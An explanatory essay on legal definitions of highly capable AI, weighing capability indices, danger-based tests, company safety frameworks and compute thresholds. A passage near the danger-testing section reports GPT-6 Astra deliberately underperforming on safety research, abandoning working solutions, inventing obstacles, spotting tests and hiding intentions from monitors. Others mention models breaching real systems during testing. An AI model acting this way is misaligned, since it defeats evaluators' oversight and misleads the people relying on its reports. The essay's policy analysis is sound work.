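The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to solve this. It drew on nearly 40 benchmarks when it began, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. The method comes from Epoch AI's work with Google DeepMind researchers, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It relies on overlap in which models took which tests. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, B's results allow a comparison of A with C.

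The index gives each model one number for its ability. Each benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score, as a share between 0 and 1, is then a logistic function, an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals the difficulty, its expected score is 50%. A model whose ability is far above the difficulty scores close to 100%, and one far below scores close to zero. The slope sets how quickly scores rise in between. A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that together best reproduce all the recorded scores.

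The scale is arbitrary, because adding ten to every ability and difficulty would not change any prediction, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and warns that a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. It scores only models with at least four benchmark results.

A worked example shows what a gap on the index means. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, fits a simplified version of these curves. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, a score of 50% corresponds to an ability of 161.6, and a score of 95% to about 176. The first figure is the benchmark's difficulty. The two together give the slope:

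slope = ln(0.95 / 0.05) / (176 − 161.6) = 2.94 / 14.4 ≈ 0.20

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, an ability of 162.5. On this curve the expected scores are:

- GPT-5: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.20 × (150 − 161.6))) ≈ 0.09, or 9%
- Claude Fable 5: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.20 × (162.5 − 161.6))) ≈ 0.54, or 54%

A 12.5-point gap separates a model that fails almost all of these problems from one that solves about half. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, GPT-5 would score 98% and Fable 5 almost 100%, so the same gap would be indistinguishable from noise.

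This is also why a benchmark becomes less informative as models master it. One point of ability changes the FrontierMath score by about five percentage points when the score is near 50%, but by only about one when it is near 95%. By the post's estimate, the uncertainty in ability from a single score is therefore 0.75 points near 50% and 4 points near 95%. The post warns that its curves rest on very simplified assumptions, so these figures are little more than illustrative.

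### The November revision and its critics

On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, a report with Emilia Álvarez, Barry (2026) explains that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and lets people compare models directly. A Bayesian fit estimates a range of possible values for each ability, and how probable each value is given the scores, rather than a single best value.

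A Bayesian fit suits a legal test built on the word "match" because a regulator could use it to estimate the probability that a given model is at least as capable as the leader. Someone would still have to choose the probability to use as the cut-off. In Epoch AI's data from September, before the change, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The central estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all fell within that interval, so a regulator could not have confidently named a single leader.

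A week after the change, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the rise from 162.5 may come from the new method rather than better models.

Tim H (2026) criticises the revision's handling of perfect scores in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A logistic curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability, and whoever fits the curve has to replace it with a slightly lower score. With a slope of 0.20, counting a perfect score as 99% puts the model 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while counting it as 99.9% puts it 35 points above. That difference equals about ten months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The effect on a real index score would be smaller because other benchmarks also constrain the estimate, but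 the best models now do reach 100% on some tests.

A more basic objection is that ability may not be one thing. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside project that rebuilt Barry's model, estimates four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It finds that AI models have passed every group of people on scientific knowledge, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. No single ranking could put people and models in the right order on both. Models could also rank differently against each other on different abilities, so "the most advanced" would refer to different models depending on the ability. The fit is a little unstable, since four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently enough to move its forecasts by months or years.

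Epoch AI accepts part of this point. It publishes separate indices for fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, and notes that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. The general index is therefore of little use for the UK's second category.

### GPT-5, one year on

GPT-5 illustrates how a moving capability threshold affects a model. OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025, five days after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. It was the most capable model at the time, according to Epoch AI's data.

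| Date | Leading model on the index | Its score | GPT-5's distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 3.1 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 5.1 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 11.7 |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 12.5 |

It is clear that GPT-5 matched the most advanced models at its release and no longer did a year later, but the date it fell behind depends on the margin used. If the leading group includes every model within five points of the best, GPT-5 left it on December 11, 2025, four months after joining. Five points is a meaningful margin because, when the index began, Epoch AI found that a difference of that size roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of software task a model could complete.

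Under the EU AI Act, GPT-5 would probably remain classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk even after falling behind the most advanced models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates its training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue against the classification when it notifies the Commission, but OpenAI had no case for GPT-5 at that point. The six-monthly reassessment is for models that the Commission designated itself, and the guidelines provide no equivalent for a model that was classified through the presumption and then fell behind.

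Inkling-Small, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, scored 150.2, slightly above GPT-5. If its training had passed the threshold, its developer could have pointed out that it was 12 points behind the leading model. The developers of two models with nearly the same measured ability could then have different duties because one model came out eleven months earlier.

### Arguments for and against a moving line

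Seger and colleagues avoided the word "frontier" because a model can still be dangerous after better ones have overtaken it. They advised caution in releasing such models too, "all else being equal".

The GPT-5 case supports them, at least on ability. On April 20, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.0. Anyone could now download a model with about the same general ability as the world's best model eight months earlier. If that level of ability justified special duties in August 2025, the release of better models did not make it safer. It had become riskier in one respect, because OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-5 and cut them off, but nobody can recall a downloaded model.

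A relative test sets no minimum level of capability, so passing it doesn't show that a model can do any particular task, harmful or useful. In 2019 it would have put GPT-2 in the top class, even though GPT-2 struggled to stay on topic for more than a few paragraphs. The leading models of 2026 also have gaps. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November the group tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of its index.

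One argument for a moving line is that it keeps the number of covered models small. A fixed line at GPT-5's score of 150 would have covered one model on the day GPT-5 came out and about 40 by mid-August 2026, from ten developers, counting smaller and larger versions separately. A line five points below the leader would have covered seven models on the day GPT-5 came out and eight by mid-August 2026, and all eight came from OpenAI or Anthropic. That is a real advantage if the duties are expensive and the regulator has few staff who can check compliance.

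The other half of the defence is that people know less about the most advanced models. When a model is the first to reach some level of ability, nobody has seen what a model at that level can do. A year later, many people have used models like it, researchers have published their weaknesses, and defenders have had time to respond. Seger and colleagues themselves offer some support for this. They observe that people have often discovered a model's abilities only after its release, and they think some models are too risky to open-source "at least initially" but may become safe to release as society grows more resilient.

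If resilience can make a model safe to release, the threshold should rise as defences improve. But the frontier rises because developers train better models, and hospitals, water companies and software firms have no particular reason to improve their defences at the same rate. If they are slower, a threshold tied to the frontier will lift the duties on models too early.

### How far behind the open models are

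Defenders have only as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the most advanced models, and for general ability that time is short. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the general index, since January 2026. Its earlier calculation gave three months and about 7 points. The true lag may be longer, since there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

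The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index for that field. The best open-weight model on it, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. An earlier version drew on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

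A model half a year behind the most advanced ones can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of a widely used web browser, for about $1,000 each. A definition that covers only models matching the leaders in their field would exclude GLM-5.3.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is gloomier about the shrinking gap. He argues that if open-weight models soon catch up with Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity, debating who may use Mythos achieves little. He is probably right that limits on leading models can't keep an ability away from attackers for long. But a threshold that moves with the frontier still gives defenders a few months to prepare, because developers who must test the most advanced models find out what anyone will soon be able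 to download.

This approach works much less well for covering the open models themselves, because a margin narrow enough to keep the class small also excludes them. In mid-August 2026, Kimi K3, which Moonshot had scheduled for open-weight release in July, was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, just outside a five-point margin. Widening the margin to 8 points, the average gap, would have included Kimi K3 but also raised the number of models in the class from 8 to 22.

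## Capability measured by the harm a model could enable

A model can match the best in the world without being able to do anything dangerous, so some definitions refer directly to danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The risks it describes are significant physical harm, or disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through misuse or by accident. The UK government adopted the term "frontier" a few months later but defined it by comparison with the best existing models, so a model can be frontier under one definition but not the other.

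### Frontier AI and the dual-use foundation model

Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of abilities that might be dangerous enough:

- enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons,
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each person, with little instruction from the user,
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power that could cause catastrophic harm,
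- evading human control through deception.

They admitted that they didn't know where to draw the line and that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation. They chose "could" over "do" because many of the duties they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They didn't think any model then in use had such abilities, but wanted regulators to assume the next generation might.

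President Biden's Executive Order 14110 turned a similar idea into a legal term that October. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its broad training data, wide applicability and size, and partly by strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Its examples, which don't include disinformation, are close to three of the four above: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control.

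The order's definition includes models that someone could "easily" modify to perform well at the dangerous tasks, so a developer can't avoid it by releasing a model that needs only a little more fine-tuning to do them. But the order gives no measure of "easily", and a week of fine-tuning that is easy for a company with its own chips is hard for someone with a laptop.

A model still counts even if its developer has added technical safeguards against dangerous uses. Safeguards limit who can use a capability without removing it, and users often find ways around them. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its built-in safeguards, a risk the order mentions in discussing open models. The European Commission similarly does not count safety measures as evidence against high-impact capabilities.

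The order's minimum of tens of billions of parameters fits badly with the rest of its definition, because it applied regardless of how dangerous a model was. That minimum alone would probably have excluded the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which outscored GPT-4o on the Joint Research Centre's test.

The order only required companies to report on such models. It set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations for reporting, to apply until the Commerce Department set technical conditions. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. Under his own order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers can volunteer models still in development for this check. The Congressional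 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the arrangement as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

Anderljung and colleagues had considered giving an expert regulator this kind of discretion. A regulator can update its list of dangerous abilities as it learns more, but it may also keep adding to the list until it burdens developers of harmless models. A legislature could limit that by naming factors the regulator must weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm. They expected estimates of scale and probability to be very difficult and contentious.

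### The argument from danger to general capability

These definitions cover only foundation models that are already highly capable, or large, and then ask whether they are dangerous. The reasoning that connects general capability to danger has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The special duties exist to prevent severe harm.
2. Severe harm comes from particular abilities, such as designing a weapon or breaking into well-defended computers.
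3. Those abilities grow as a model's general capability grows.
4. General capability therefore marks out the models that need the special duties.

The first premise reflects a choice about the law's purpose. A recruiting program that discriminates can do a lot of damage without any of the listed abilities, but Anderljung and colleagues meant their rules to be part of a wider set, in which other rules would address such harms.

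The harm a model could enable is mostly a good measure of its capability when the concern is misuse, though an attacker also needs materials, time and a weak target. It is a less convincing measure when the model causes the harm by itself, because that harm depends heavily on what people let the model control. A less capable model that manages a laboratory's security could do more damage than a more capable one that only answers questions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and it requires only a "moderate" capacity for acting alone and covertly.

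The third premise can be tested, and the evidence on it is mixed.

### Does hacking skill follow general skill?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures in November 2026 that support the premise. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

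where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from e^−0.99, or 37%, to e^−0.91, or 40%. Pachocki writes that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once models got below 0.8 (45%). At about 0.76 (47%), a model began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects another such step between 0.70 and 0.68, at about 50%.

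So one general measure seems to have tracked at least one dangerous ability. But OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal code, and a model that predicts code well is likely to be good at finding flaws in code, so the figures are much weaker evidence about biology. Pachocki also points out that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so two models with the same perplexity can differ in what they can do.

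The closest thing to an experiment comes from Moonshot. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. Without the removal the gain would have been 57.5 points, and with it the gain was still 48, so about 83% of the improvement survived. Scores near 100% squeeze differences together, and correcting for this with log-odds, the scale behind the Epoch index's curves, gives about 73%:

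- full training: ln(0.905 / 0.095) ≈ 2.25
- without cyberattack material: ln(0.81 / 0.19) ≈ 1.45
- predecessor: ln(0.33 / 0.67) ≈ −0.71
- share of the gain that survived: (1.45 + 0.71) / (2.25 + 0.71) ≈ 0.73

Most of the new hacking skill apparently came with general skill at programming and at working through long tasks, as the premise predicts. This is only one model and one test, though, and Moonshot's filter may have missed some material. The removal did raise the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro has open weights, so someone with the right data could fine-tune the missing material back in.

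However, models with similar general ability can differ widely in hacking skill. Fortune (2026) described Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 as close to Anthropic's Fable, and Epoch AI's index put it not far behind. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it far behind at attacking software. TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. The Decoder suggests a possible cause is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which may pass on general knowledge better than hacking skill.

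K3 was still dangerous in absolute terms. The agencies judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping.

A table from NIST, the US standards agency, shows a similar mismatch among seven models. Their scores ranged from 85.5% to 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and from 16.7% to 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The ranges differ partly because MMLU-Pro was fairly easy for all seven. But the model that scored lowest on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, came second on Cybench, so a ranking by general knowledge would have made it look like the least worrying of the seven.

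A model built for one technical purpose may also be strong enough in its field to help someone do serious harm while being useless for everything else, and no measure of general capability would identify it. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded such models. They argued that the builder of a dangerous narrow tool usually intends or at least foresees the harm, which makes it easier to hold the builder liable, and that any gaps in existing laws should be fixed urgently. This argument is less persuasive when someone built the tool for a good purpose without considering misuse. The UK included narrow models through its category of "highly capable narrow AI", and the 2023 US order set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

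Even where the premise holds, it doesn't show when a particular ability will appear. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model's overall error falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but specific skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have appeared quite suddenly. Some researchers argue that these jumps are an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing outcomes are often the ones that matter, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or doesn't. An attack on a computer system is similar, because nearly getting in does no damage.

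General capability is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to test for danger, but it is a poor substitute for the tests themselves, especially when comparing models of similar general ability.

### The thresholds in company frameworks

The leading developers already run such tests under their own safety policies. Each policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protections.

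| Area | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | one threshold for known weapons, one for novel ones | High and Critical | yes |
| Cyberattacks | none | High and Critical | yes |
| Automating AI research | yes | High and Critical | yes, in one domain with misalignment |
| Models working against their developers | yes, for models in high-stakes positions | under study, no threshold | yes, in one domain with AI research |
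| Manipulating people | none | outside the framework | yes |

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold covers models that could replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

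The company switched on its stronger protections, called ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold, although it had not shown that the model had. The current policy commits the company to keeping protections at least that strong.

Anthropic's policy also contains its own definition of "highly capable", which is far stricter than Seger and colleagues' 2023 definition. A model qualifies if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and there are two ways to do that:

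- The company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible main cause.

Anthropic gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is a factor of nine. At twice that rate, one year brings two years of progress, a factor of 81.

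Under the policy's July revision, the threshold is not met if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. This makes sense for a company worried about runaway self-improvement, but it makes the second route depend on more than a model's ability. The same model could count as highly capable when chips are plentiful but not when they are scarce. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

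In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier, lower threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each of its three areas. When OpenAI introduced the levels, it explained that a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a model at Critical could open up new ones. The Critical level for cyberattacks is the most demanding threshold that any developer has declared reached. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human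 help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI grew more confident over time that its model Astra had reached the Critical capability threshold. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal testing and assessments by experts, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. When it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, it declared that the model met the threshold.

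Some of the most telling evidence in this period came from accidents. A different, unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached real systems during testing. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* mentions both incidents and reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework now that its models are approaching or crossing the thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier post on the 2025 version, noted that that version did not yet specify how the company would respond to Critical capability.

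Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the addition but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. This objection applies to some degree to all three companies, because each decides for itself whether its model has reached a threshold.

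The three lists also differ on which abilities are dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues include personalised disinformation among their four examples, and Google DeepMind has a level for manipulation, but OpenAI handles persuasion through its usage rules. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for Astra's most alarming ability. A legislature that adopted "dangerous capabilities" as its test would first have to settle these differences.

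### Why the test is hard to run in advance

When rules depend on a test of danger, or on any other capability test, a developer can't know before training whether they will apply. For this reason, some of Anderljung's co-authors preferred to define frontier AI by whether a developer is trying to create new and broad capabilities.

One alternative they discuss is to use models already known to be safe as a reference. If testing shows that a model lacks dangerous abilities, models expected to perform worse than it are exempt. This works only if people can predict which models will perform worse, and a smaller model trained on less data may still perform better if it uses a better algorithm.

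Testing a finished model also has problems, because testers see only the abilities they manage to draw out, and this elicitation takes skill and effort. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the software around it. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests for dangerous abilities had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the tests were unlikely to have missed much. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that seven company policies cover elicitation, while twelve cover accountability.

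A model can also gain abilities after testing, as customers fine-tune it, connect it to a search engine or build it into a larger program, and as users discover better prompts. Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months and being able to withdraw a model quickly. If the results are inconclusive, they suggest restricting who can obtain the weights and monitoring the model for perhaps a year. These measures no longer help once anyone can download the model, because the developer can't withdraw it.

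Tests also become less useful as models improve. A low score on a well-run test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score is weaker evidence that it has the ability, because real attacks are messier than tests. Once models reach the top of a test, their scores neither rule out the ability nor prove it, so companies end up saying that they "cannot rule out" a capability. In 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests fixed in advance, because they might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and it now writes a reasoned case for each model.

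The newest problem is that a model may not try its best. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without revealing it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no such gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and the company's monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance.

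These were research tasks, not tests of dangerous abilities, so the result doesn't show that Astra's danger scores are too low. But a test of whether a model can build a cyberattack might raise such doubts. If the same gap appeared there, testers would measure less than two-thirds of the model's real ability.

Astra also often recognises when it is being tested. Transformer reports that Astra's written reasoning mentioned this much more than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, thought this made Apollo's tests somewhat useless. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers instructed it to, could hide its intentions from the systems that read its reasoning, although it was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The problem of unreliable tests is worst for the most capable models, which a danger-based definition most needs to classify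 correctly.

OpenAI has responded by treating the result as provisional. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from training to staff use, and another before public release. A law could do the same, but a developer's duties could then change several times during the life of one model.

### Danger compared with what?

Tests of danger also need a baseline. Anderljung and colleagues count an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what people could manage without it. If a library book already explains how to make a certain weapon, a chatbot that repeats the book adds little risk. This added risk is called marginal risk. The 2023 order included a version of the idea in the phrase "substantially lowering the barrier of entry", and OpenAI's framework tracks only harms that are "net new".

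The argument for counting only the harm a model adds beyond what other sources already enable is that many useful things, including search engines and chemistry degrees, would otherwise count as dangerous. This approach also ties duties to harm they could prevent, since restricting a model does little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

Comparing a model with the help attackers can already get elsewhere becomes a problem when "elsewhere" includes other AI models. Suppose each new model helps an attacker 10% more than the best one already available, and everybody agrees that 10% isn't significant. After ten releases the attacker has about 2.6 times as much help as at the start (1.1^10 ≈ 2.59), yet no release has counted as dangerous, because each developer could truthfully say that a rival's model was nearly as good.

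Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for novel weapons by comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so later releases by competitors don't raise the threshold. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what other developers' models already make possible. If added risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report.

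California's SB 53 does something similar by leaving other foundation models out of its comparison with public sources.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback. More and more models will pass a threshold set against the models of 2023, just as more will pass one based on human ability. Defences will also improve, and Anderljung and colleagues accept that a model becomes less risky as society gets better at coping with it.

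The right baseline may depend on the decision. To decide whether a model belongs to the dangerous class, a regulator should compare it with a world without advanced AI. Otherwise, models would stop qualifying as equally dangerous ones became common. To decide whether to block one more release, it makes sense to compare the model with what attackers can already download. Kimi K3, which could attack weakly defended company networks, would belong in the class by the first baseline. But blocking another open-weight model of the same ability a month later would have protected very few of those companies, because attackers could already download Kimi K3.

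## Training compute as the legal test for high capability

Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and South Korea use training compute to decide which models get extra duties, largely because a developer can calculate it in advance. They set the threshold at either 10^25 or 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year fall below the higher threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.

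### Where the lines stand

| Rule | Line, in operations | Effect of crossing it | Revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | more than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | the developer reports to the government | none | revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 | the Act presumes high-impact capabilities | none | duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
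| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | at least 10^26 | safety duties, if the system also meets conditions on how advanced and how risky it is | none for these duties | since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 | a foundation model becomes a "frontier model" | over $500 million a year for the fullest duties | since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | more than 10^26 | the model becomes a "frontier model" | over $500 million a year | from January 1, 2027 |

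The EU allows exceptions to its compute threshold in both directions. A provider whose model is above 10^25 operations can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for the Commission to consider, including benchmark results, the size of the training data, and whether at least 10,000 business users in the EU have registered to use the model. California and New York include their compute threshold in the definition of a frontier model. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations therefore isn't a frontier model there, however capable it is, and officials can't designate it as one.

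California adds a second tier of duties based on revenue. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when releasing such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

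Revenue is an odd measure of who can afford safety work, because a start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments added the revenue test.

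### What developers have to count

A compute threshold is only clear if the rule for counting compute is clear, and the annex to the European Commission's guidelines has the most detailed rule. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The count starts with the large pretraining run and continues as long as the provider keeps developing the model, so a model can cross the threshold after its release.

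| Counts toward the 10^25 | Need not count |
|---|---|
| pretraining, fine-tuning and any other computation that updates the parameters | tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including the data the provider throws away | generating synthetic data that is public |
| training any parameters that the provider merges into the model or starts it from | training the parent model in distillation |
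| | research that helps only through what people learn from it, such as failed experiments |
| | training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |
| | repeating calculations to save memory |

Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a provider has a model generate 100 passages, keeps the best 10, and trains a model of the same size on those. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. For each token of passage length, generation therefore takes 100 × 2 = 200 operations per parameter and training takes 10 × 6 = 60. The Commission's rule counts both generation and training, for a total of 260.

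The annex doesn't mention the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, but the general rule seems to include them because the model learns from them. The annex is clearer that compute for merged models counts, so the total for the K2 Team's flagship would include the compute for all five specialised copies merged into it.

California's law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It doesn't mention synthetic data. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for training and another 4 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic training text, its total would be 1.2 × 10^26 under the EU's rule, but it could argue that it was still below California's threshold of 10^26.

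Providers may estimate training compute from the model's size and data or from the hardware. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the annex assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and half that in practice. At the practical speed, 20,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 117. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips do low-precision arithmetic faster, so a developer that uses it reaches the threshold sooner.

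The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 could therefore have a true total anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. That error is small compared with the differences between models' compute totals. The exclusions could matter much more. A company could train a very large model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one whose total stays below 10^25. That total would include only the compute used to train the smaller model and to generate private text for it with the larger one.

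### The argument for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the best-known case for a compute threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training compute is the most suitable measure available for a first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, is quantifiable, is known early, and can be checked by outsiders. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to a notification and closer examination of the model, and the results of that examination, rather than the compute figure, should determine the safety measures.

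Training compute can be estimated before training starts, and this is the advantage that other measures are least able to match. According to the EU AI Act's recitals, training takes considerable planning and providers allocate the compute beforehand. Benchmark scores, user numbers and tests for dangerous abilities all come later. Knowing the compute early is a little less useful than it was, though, because developers now do more work after pretraining and may not decide how much until they see how the model turns out.

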